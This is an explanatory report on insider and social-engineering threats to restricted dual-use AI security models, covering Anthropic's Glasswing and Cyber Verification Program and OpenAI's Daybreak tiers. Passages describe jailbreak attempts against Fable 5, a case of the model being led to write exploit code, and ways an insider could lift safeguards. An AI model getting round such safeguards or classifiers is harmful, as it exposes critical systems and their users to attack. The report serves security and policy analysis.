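# Insider and Social-Engineering Threats to Restricted Dual-Use AI Models

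## Restricted models, the people who can reach them, and what an attacker can take

A dual-use AI model is one whose abilities serve both protection and attack. Developers worry most about models' ability to find flaws in software and to help with the kind of biology that could produce a weapon. In 2026 the leading developers began to limit who may use their strongest models for security work, or who may use them with fewer safeguards, a practice called restricted access. A well-resourced attacker, meaning a state service or large criminal group that can spend money, time and staff on a single target, may not be able to open its own account. It can then try to fool, pay or threaten somebody who has one.

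### Why the same skill helps both sides

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. To repair such a mistake, somebody has to find it, work out its cause and usually demonstrate that it does real damage, since maintainers can easily dismiss a report without a demonstration. An attacker goes through the same steps, but then runs the demonstration (an exploit) against unpatched machines instead of writing a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls, that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. One of Anthropic's models found the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it after the company told them. A criminal group that found it first could have used it to crash firewalls.

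Much depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly everyone else installs the fix, which is often slow. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, notes that public agencies keep long patch cycles because downtime in their systems can hurt the public. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so have no fix for. Attackers may not have found it either, so the number of zero-days a model has discovered is not a count of attacks.

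Anthropic argues that many software flaws went unnoticed for years because only a few experts could find and exploit them, and that AI models have now sharply cut the cost and skill required. The main case for restriction is that a developer that sells this skill to everyone also sells it to people who used to be held back by a lack of expertise. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it credited with finding thousands of serious flaws, to selected organisations under an initiative named Project Glasswing and said it had no plans for a general release. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing selective access as a strategy on which the leading laboratories were converging. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classed GPT-6 Astra in September as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability.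 It planned to open the model's advanced security functions at first only to a small group of testers. These judgements about capability come from the companies themselves, which also sell the models.

The same concern arises in biology. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after they tested the models and could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons.

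A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A restricted model is instead available through hosted access, which means it runs on the servers of its provider or a partner. Users send requests to it, and the provider can monitor those requests and cut a user off. Developers widen access through staged release, which gives the model to successively larger groups, and trusted access, which gives verified users abilities that are blocked for others. Anthropic has done both. It started with about 50 organisations. In June it added 150 more, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported, and in October it opened a verification programme with three levels of access.

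### Who can reach a restricted model

The developer's own staff get access first, often long before anyone else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic had its restricted model internally for at least six weeks. The paper sorts staff access by type. Some people can only send the model requests. Others can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material to change what it will and will not do. Others, hopefully fewer, can reach the weights. Research staff may need all three types of access. Operations staff, who manage servers, storage and accounts, may never query the model, but their permissions can let them control who else reaches it.

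Evaluators sometimes need a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the usual safety filters, because they cannot measure how well a model can answer dangerous requests if it refuses them. Some evaluators are not employees. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. Delaney and colleagues also point to a virology trial in which Anthropic supplied a helpful-only version of its restricted model. Some people outside the company's core staff therefore have access to the least protected versions.

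Contractors may hold any of these permissions, depending on what the developer hired them to do. People can also reach the model through a contractor's or supplier's own systems, called a vendor environment. The contractor or supplier is partly responsible for securing it.

Cloud hosts are a special case because a model can run on their machines only if its weights are there too. Anthropic offers its restricted models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft and gave everyone else access through an API, a connection over which programs send requests. A host's engineers may work close to the weights, the file that matters most, without having an account on the model.

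Partner firms and their employees make up the largest outside group. Their permitted uses depend on their access level, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the most detailed published account of these levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and confirming suspected flaws. Red Team Access, for firms and in-house teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, also allows exploit development and is limited to 75 people in each organisation. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight systems, and is limited to 25 people in each organisation. Verified individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteer maintainers of free software, can have only Defense Access. Under the managed-service arrangement, a partner's customers receive finished work that the partner's staff have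 reviewed, but never send requests to the model themselves.

The total number of people with access is hard to estimate. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many employees and contractors hold each type of access and how many can use versions with reduced filters. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

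### Four things an attacker may want

An attacker may want a login, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, the weights, or knowledge of how the developer made the model. How likely the developer is to notice and undo the loss depends heavily on which of these the attacker takes.

| What the attacker gets | Can the developer notice? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A login to the hosted model | Often, if it keeps and checks usage records | Yes, for future use |
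| Hosted use of a version with fewer safeguards | Often, but with fewer refusals to raise an alarm | Yes, for future use |
| The weights | Mainly while the copying is under way | No |
| Knowledge of how the model was made | Seldom | No |

A stolen login is the least serious loss. In April 2026, Anthropic ended one such case by revoking the access of unauthorised users who had come in through a vendor environment. Revocation blocks further requests, but the attacker keeps any answers already saved, and a working exploit remains usable until somebody patches the flaw. Detecting an intruder also depends on records. Anthropic requires participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations with an exemption for its most capable models may use the programme internally without data retention.

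Ordinary accounts are subject to refusals and automatic filters. Accounts on the offensive levels have fewer of them, and a helpful-only version has the usual safety filters removed. One red-team employee's login may therefore be worth more to an attacker than many ordinary ones. Refused requests also warn the developer of possible misuse, so when the model refuses less, monitors have to pick out misuse from permitted work that looks much the same.

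An attacker who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's best chance is to catch the transfer itself. This is why Delaney and colleagues list limits on the rate of data transfer and a rule that several people must approve sensitive operations. Once the copy runs on the thief's own computers, the developer can no longer see the requests or cut off access, and the thief can train the safety measures away. The thief needs enough hardware to run a very large model, which rules out most criminals but few states. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

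Knowledge is the hardest of the four to guard because it is in so many places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines it as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and finds it in source code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads. An insight can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas weights, RAND observes, can be kept in one well-defended place.

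NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with OpenAI who said that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores and that the shared store does not contain the weights. Both accounts can be true, because a company may protect its weights fairly well while knowledge circulates among its staff. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged one of OpenAI's engineers with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. If a recorder has already captured sensitive information, finding the device does not recover that information.

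A thief who steals knowledge rather than weights still has to build a model with their own chips and engineers, which takes time. But the knowledge carries over to the thief's later models, while stolen weights are fixed at the abilities of the model they came from. Which loss is worse depends on whether the thief wants to attack something this month or catch up over several years.

### Insiders, willing and unwilling

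An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whom an attacker tricks, bribes or coerces into helping. A malicious insider acts on his own plan. The Justice Department accused Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of taking over 500 confidential files while covertly working for companies based in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A bribed insider may have had no plan until somebody offered money. A coerced insider acts out of fear, for instance for relatives abroad. A deceived insider helps an attacker without knowing it, for example by approving a login for a caller who claims to be from the IT department, or by opening a file that seems to come from a colleague. Social engineering means gaining access by deceiving or pressuring people instead of breaking software.

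These differences matter because no single defence covers every case. A check before hiring may turn up debts or undeclared employers, but it does little about a loyal employee who makes a mistake two years later. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) judges the commercial background checks that most technology companies use to be insufficient even against the threats they are meant for. Training helps people recognise a false caller, and a confidential channel for reporting threats, which Delaney and colleagues also recommend, gives a coerced employee a way to get help. Neither does much to stop someone who has decided to steal.

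All four have a valid account. Security against outsiders relies largely on passwords, registered devices and closed networks to keep out people without permission. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) contrasts an external attacker, who must get past the company's perimeter, with an insider, who starts with legitimate credentials and knows the systems. The insider passes every entry check because the password, the device and the permission are all genuine. The remaining controls apply to conduct after entry, such as narrow permissions, records of use, alarms for unusual behaviour and a second person's approval. These are harder to run well. An evaluator who asks a model for dangerous material is usually doing her job, and the request looks the same when she is acting for someone else.

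OpenAI's shared code store was so large and tangled that it may have deterred some thieves, according to the people Reuters spoke to, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, placed sophisticated insiders outside what the company's security standard at the time could defend against.

### Where the views divide

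All sides in this debate agree that the models are dual-use, but they disagree about who should have them. Some would give them first to a few chosen defenders, and others to everyone who passes verification. Some want developers to secure their staff and their weights before anything else, and others think that withholding a model mainly delays the people who would use it for repairs. These views differ on three questions.

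Giving more partners access to a restricted model helps more defenders, but it also gives an attacker more people to approach, because each partner brings employees the developer has never met. Anyone who thinks vetting and monitoring work tolerably well can accept wide access, while those who doubt it will want to limit access to a small group, or will doubt that even a small group can be relied on.

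Whether restricting a model reduces misuse depends partly on whether attackers can get a comparable ability another way, through a rival's model, an open-weight model, a leak or a theft. Keeping an attacker out of one company's model achieves little if another model would work as well. Where no substitute is good enough, restriction may stop many attackers with modest resources, even if it fails against the few who are best equipped.

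Lead time is the period in which defenders have an ability that attackers do not yet have. In April 2026, Anthropic expected that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. A lead of a few months may be enough to repair a browser whose makers can send an update to every user, but it is much less useful to a hospital or water company that takes longer than that to install an update.

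## The view that a few chosen defenders should have the model first

Some people want a restricted model to go first to a few organisations whose code many others run. A flaw in a web browser, for example, is in every copy, and usually only the maker can fix it. If the maker uses the model to find the flaw, one fix protects everyone who installs the update. A hospital with the same model might also find the flaw, but it would still have to wait for the maker to fix it. Project Glasswing follows this reasoning. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that fixing its partners' code reduces risk for "billions of end users".

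A small group of partners is also easier to watch, because the developer can learn what normal work looks like at each one. It leaves an attacker fewer employees to bribe or fool.

### GPT-2 and staged release

Developers were withholding models years before models could find serious software flaws. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company withheld the trained model out of concern about malicious uses and released a much smaller version as an experiment. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the uses OpenAI had in mind: fake news, email impersonation and mass-produced abusive posts.

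OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of weights, or parameters. It released the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Larger versions wrote more convincing text, so between releases OpenAI studied how people were using the smaller ones. The delay also gave other researchers time to prepare, and in May OpenAI published sample text from all four sizes so that they could train programs to detect GPT-2's writing.

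Four research institutions had early access to the larger versions. They studied, among other things, whether people could recognize the model's text and how extremists might use it. OpenAI's template agreement barred partners from passing the model on and required a progress update every four weeks. These partners could study the danger but, unlike a browser maker, couldn't fix what an attacker might target.

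Meanwhile, students were building their own versions. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI had not known how quickly others would catch up, and it largely could not find out how far the replications had got. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

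It is hard to tell how much harm the nine-month delay prevented. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no large-scale misuse. That could mean the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was not much use to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that states and sophisticated criminal groups were much harder to observe, and expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate resources.

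They also identified a trade-off in admitting more partners, which makes it more likely that a hack or leak will release the model early. Three years later, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### Structured access

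OpenAI released each version of GPT-2 as a file, which it couldn't control once somebody had downloaded it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls this selective disclosure, meaning that the developer chooses which information to release and which to keep. He argues that it suits dual-use technology badly because recipients can pass the information on, the developer can't take it back if it proves more dangerous than expected, and no amount of information permits only the good uses. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were sometimes offensive. Users who found replacement code online had the complete chatbot, and the others couldn't run it at all.

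Shevlane's alternative, which he calls structured access, is to let people use a model without giving them a copy. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Developers can build them into software, such as a filter on answers, or into procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing those limits by retraining the model or building their own version. A developer might keep the weights private and cap the number of requests so that nobody can collect enough answers to train an imitation.

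Both sets work best with hosted access, which also lets the provider withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way. It allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

Structured access solves the problem of the downloaded file, but it still depends on approved users staying honest and keeping control of their accounts.

### Project Glasswing

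Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a short list of organisations hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview. It named twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations, which it did not name, that build or maintain critical software. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic said it aimed to give the defenders of widely used infrastructure "a head start".

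Partners may use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for partners' use of the model. After that, it planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they send and $125 per million the model writes. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donations follow from the argument about reach, since large companies build their products on free software that volunteers often maintain.

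A company's location and ownership also affected whether it could join. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, points out that Anthropic's terms already excluded firms in China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic had extended the ban to companies with majority owners in countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky therefore could not join, although people in many countries use their products. On reach alone, Lenovo would have been a plausible candidate. Anthropic has said it wants the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, so the programme has a geopolitical aim as well as a protective one. The programme also left out independent researchers who earn rewards for finding and reporting flaws in other companies' code.

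IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the programme. On 2 June, after the first partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains most clearly how it chose them. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, along with suppliers whose code many other organisations and governments use. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not list those requirements.

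The expansion weakened the argument that a small group is easier to watch. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations lets an attacker in during a year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for the eleven outside launch partners, 40% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The real chances are unknown, and they are not independent if partners share contractors. But each new partner adds risk, and later partners usually add less protection for a similar risk because the organisations with the widest reach tend to join first. The calculation also suggests that even 50 partners may be too many for anyone who needs to be confident that no attacker gets in. Outsiders reached the model through a vendor environment within about two weeks of the launch.

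Restricting a model to a small number of organisations can still give many people access. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members to the Specialized Access level of its October programme, which allows 25 users per organisation. If about 200 organisations filled all their places, about 5,000 people would have access.

Anthropic itself treats the small group as temporary. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It said it was holding back a general release because no developer it knew of, itself included, had yet built safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

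### One model under two names

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were now strong enough and released a new model to the public as Claude Fable 5. It gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two have separate names because of this difference in safeguards.

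Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic said the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, including some ordinary security work, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The general public therefore got most of the model's abilities, while the chosen defenders kept access to its full security abilities.

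Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview itself, so an outsider could send it requests only through a partner's account or some other way into a partner's or supplier's systems. With Mythos 5, Anthropic restricts who can use the model with safeguards removed. Any Fable customer can send requests to a service built on the same model, so an attacker can also try a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would make the model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's stated goal was to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

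The split also affects the insider threat. An employee who can change an account's safeguards could, in effect, turn Fable into Mythos for anyone using that account. A thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, and could run them without the separate classifiers.

When the public and restricted versions share a model, a problem with one can also end access to the other. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The defenders in Glasswing lost Mythos 5 three days after it arrived. The order did not cover Anthropic's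 other models.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine programming. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

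### Who chooses the defenders

A company that decides which organisations get a powerful defensive tool also decides, in part, whose customers are safer. OpenAI raised this objection in April, when it announced plans to offer its own security model to thousands of verified individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin, who told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI was promoting a competing product, but the objection doesn't depend on its motives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of Glasswing's launch partners, also sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. Their reach alone would make them obvious choices, but an outsider can't easily tell how much the business relationship influenced their selection.

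The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the initiative "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, but Mosk cites independent tests that suggest otherwise. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason does not justify withholding its security requirements or the names of all the organisations it admitted.

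Anthropic does not appear to have directly answered the objection about winners and losers. It came closest at Glasswing's launch, when it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might be the ideal home for this work in the medium term. Six months later, it was still running its own access programme. Anthropic has been firmer about limits on the government's power. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The organisations Anthropic turns away could reasonably ask it for a similar process.

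Shevlane anticipated part of this dispute when he answered the charge that structured access concentrates power. He noted that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets access. He also doubted that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. If handcuffs became widely available, for example, the police would still be the ones with legal authority to make arrests. This is a fair objection to unrestricted release, but it does little to justify letting the developer choose who gets access. A developer could keep structured access and still admit anyone who met published conditions.

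## The view that access should go to everyone who passes verification

Most people who defend computer systems run the network of a hospital or a water company, or maintain free software in their spare time, rather than work for companies like Apple or Cisco. Glasswing's 200 or so partners are a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic expected to need advanced security tools. Supporters of verified access think a developer should publish its conditions and admit everyone who meets them, rather than choose among defenders. They also think it should keep records that connect each dangerous request to a named person.

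OpenAI has made this case most openly. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria, such as strong identity checks, and rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

Automatic filters add to the pressure for some kind of special access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the public versions of its models block most cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Filters usually can't determine why somebody made a request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to write a patch or from somebody planning a break-in, so a developer that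 knows nothing about either user has to help both or refuse both.

### Differential access

Differential access, a framework from June 2025, generalises this idea. It means shaping who gets an AI system's advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The framework has three approaches, for models of increasing risk. Under "promote access", a developer offers the model openly and encourages defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", it checks users and controls which abilities each of them gets. Under "deny by default", it admits only a select few. The term therefore covers both narrow and wide programmes. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, applies it to Project Glasswing.

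To choose an approach, a developer first estimates how much the model could help an attacker, including after others have retrained it or built tools around it. It then assesses defenders' maturity, which is their ability to use the model securely, and their criticality, which is how much other people depend on them. A large software supplier may score high on both. Some critical organisations lack the skill to use such a model safely, and some skilled researchers run no important systems but do work that protects many others.

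One of the framework's example schemes concerns those researchers. Suppose a developer has a model that can find complex flaws and write exploits for them, and wants to reduce the number of flaws in widely used free software. Independent researchers and maintainers are well placed to do this, but there are too many of them to pick by hand, and the model is too dangerous to offer to everyone. The developer therefore manages access by verifying the researchers, unlocking exploit-writing for them and monitoring how they use it. This requires more administration and perhaps new technical controls.

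The framework supports verified access only up to a point. It recommends denying access by default to abilities that would give attackers the kind of advantage a state has. Even "manage access" can exclude small defenders. In one of the framework's examples, a developer using it for a potentially high-risk system leaves out small businesses because they have low maturity and few others depend on them. These businesses might instead get weaker tools derived from the model, or have a more capable organisation test their systems. Someone who wants to give every small defender direct access has to argue that the models are less dangerous than the ones in these cases, or that verification works better than the framework assumes.

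### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began piloting its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify themselves through an automated identity check, while researchers and teams that wanted more capable or less restricted models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system could send suspicious requests from unverified users to an older model, GPT-5.2. Verified users could continue potentially high-risk work, but OpenAI still banned them from stealing data, making malicious software or testing systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive projects.

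On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals could verify their identity online and businesses could apply for their teams through an OpenAI representative. Those approved by either route could use existing models with fewer interruptions for security education, defensive programming and responsible vulnerability research.

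Applicants for higher tiers had to prove their identity and show that they were cybersecurity defenders. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests. It could also analyse compiled programs for flaws or malicious functions without the source code. Although the programme's criteria were open, OpenAI first offered this model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

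OpenAI also warned that it might limit the less restricted models where it could not see how people used them. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. Others reach a model through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know little about the user or the purpose of a request. In both cases, OpenAI may be unable to check what a verified customer does with the model.

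By May there were three levels of access to the next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes them in most detail:

- Anyone could use the default version, which had standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access. It refused less when they analysed malicious software, confirmed flaws or checked that a patch worked. It still blocked the theft of login details, methods of hiding in a network and attacks on other people's systems.
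- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for permitted attacks on live systems. They faced stronger verification and account controls. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable.

OpenAI illustrated the difference between access levels with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default model declined a user's request to demonstrate the flaw and offered harmless checks instead. With trusted access, the model wrote a working exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and tested it on the local server. The request named a target but gave no evidence that the user had permission to attack it, so a great deal depended at that level on what OpenAI already knew about the account.

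From 1 June, individuals with access to the least restricted models had to use logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks somebody into typing their password into a fake login page. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system offered this protection.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of a wider security programme called Daybreak. Both are open to approved individuals and organisations, who are still verified through Trusted Access for Cyber. Daybreak Blue, the starting point for most defenders, offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some requests because of its training, so Daybreak Red offers separately trained models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for exploit development and permitted attacks.

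OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large gap between the tiers on the company's own set of advanced requests, such as ways to get around a login or gain higher permissions. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. An attacker who got into a Blue account would get little help with these tasks, though the account would still help with finding flaws. A Red account would be much more useful to them. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied a tool that reads a browser's stored cookies without triggering the computer's password prompts, while the other models refused. A tester might use such a tool to show a client how exposed its laptops are, but a thief could use it to take over accounts.

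OpenAI restricted access further because of GPT-6 Astra. A model at the company's "Critical" level can, in the right circumstances, find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited group of Daybreak organisations. Paying ChatGPT users had also expected access, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "messy rollout".

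Verification for defensive work still doesn't give users access to everything Astra could do. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, a Belarusian report on OpenAI's tests, Astra in its Blue configuration refused every task in a test that asked it to write exploits for known flaws in widely used software. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released on 5 November, completed 95% of them. OpenAI rated it Critical as well and at first offered it only to a limited number of approved Red participants. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from some researchers that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

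### Anthropic widens its programme

Anthropic was widening access to its strongest models while OpenAI was narrowing access to its own. Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic had run a verification programme that let vetted security teams use its less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. On 6 October it merged Glasswing and this programme into its Cyber Verification Program, whose three levels all include Mythos.

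An independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can now apply for Defense Access with a passport or driving licence and, if Anthropic asks for one, a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests to basic account security. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. In April, it treated a Mythos model as too dangerous for anyone outside about 50 organisations. Defense Access is open to more applicants but still comes with many safeguards.

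Red Team Access is harder to get. Organisations must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and provide evidence that they do red-team work. A smaller testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. These published conditions partly address the complaint about secrecy at Glasswing, although they are least specific for the most powerful level.

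Anthropic tested what each access level unlocks by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) adds that the model did no better with all safeguards off. Anthropic still blocks some acts under Red Team Access, such as deploying ransomware, but for the attacks in this test it relied on vetting the applicant instead of on filters.

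The two companies now run similar programmes:

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
| Offensive testing | Red, for individuals and organisations | Red Team Access, for organisations only |
| Strongest access | GPT-6 Cyber, at first for selected Red participants | Specialized Access, after a review with the US government |
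| Login security | Hardware keys for individual accounts since September | Phishing-resistant logins on the offensive levels, and on Defense Access from 15 December |
| Clients of security firms | The firm keeps control of the model | Under a managed service, clients see only finished work |

OpenAI and Anthropic still differ over individuals, as only OpenAI will consider a lone researcher for offensive work. Neither company admits everyone who can prove their identity, and both set the conditions themselves. In June Axios was already describing this as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies.

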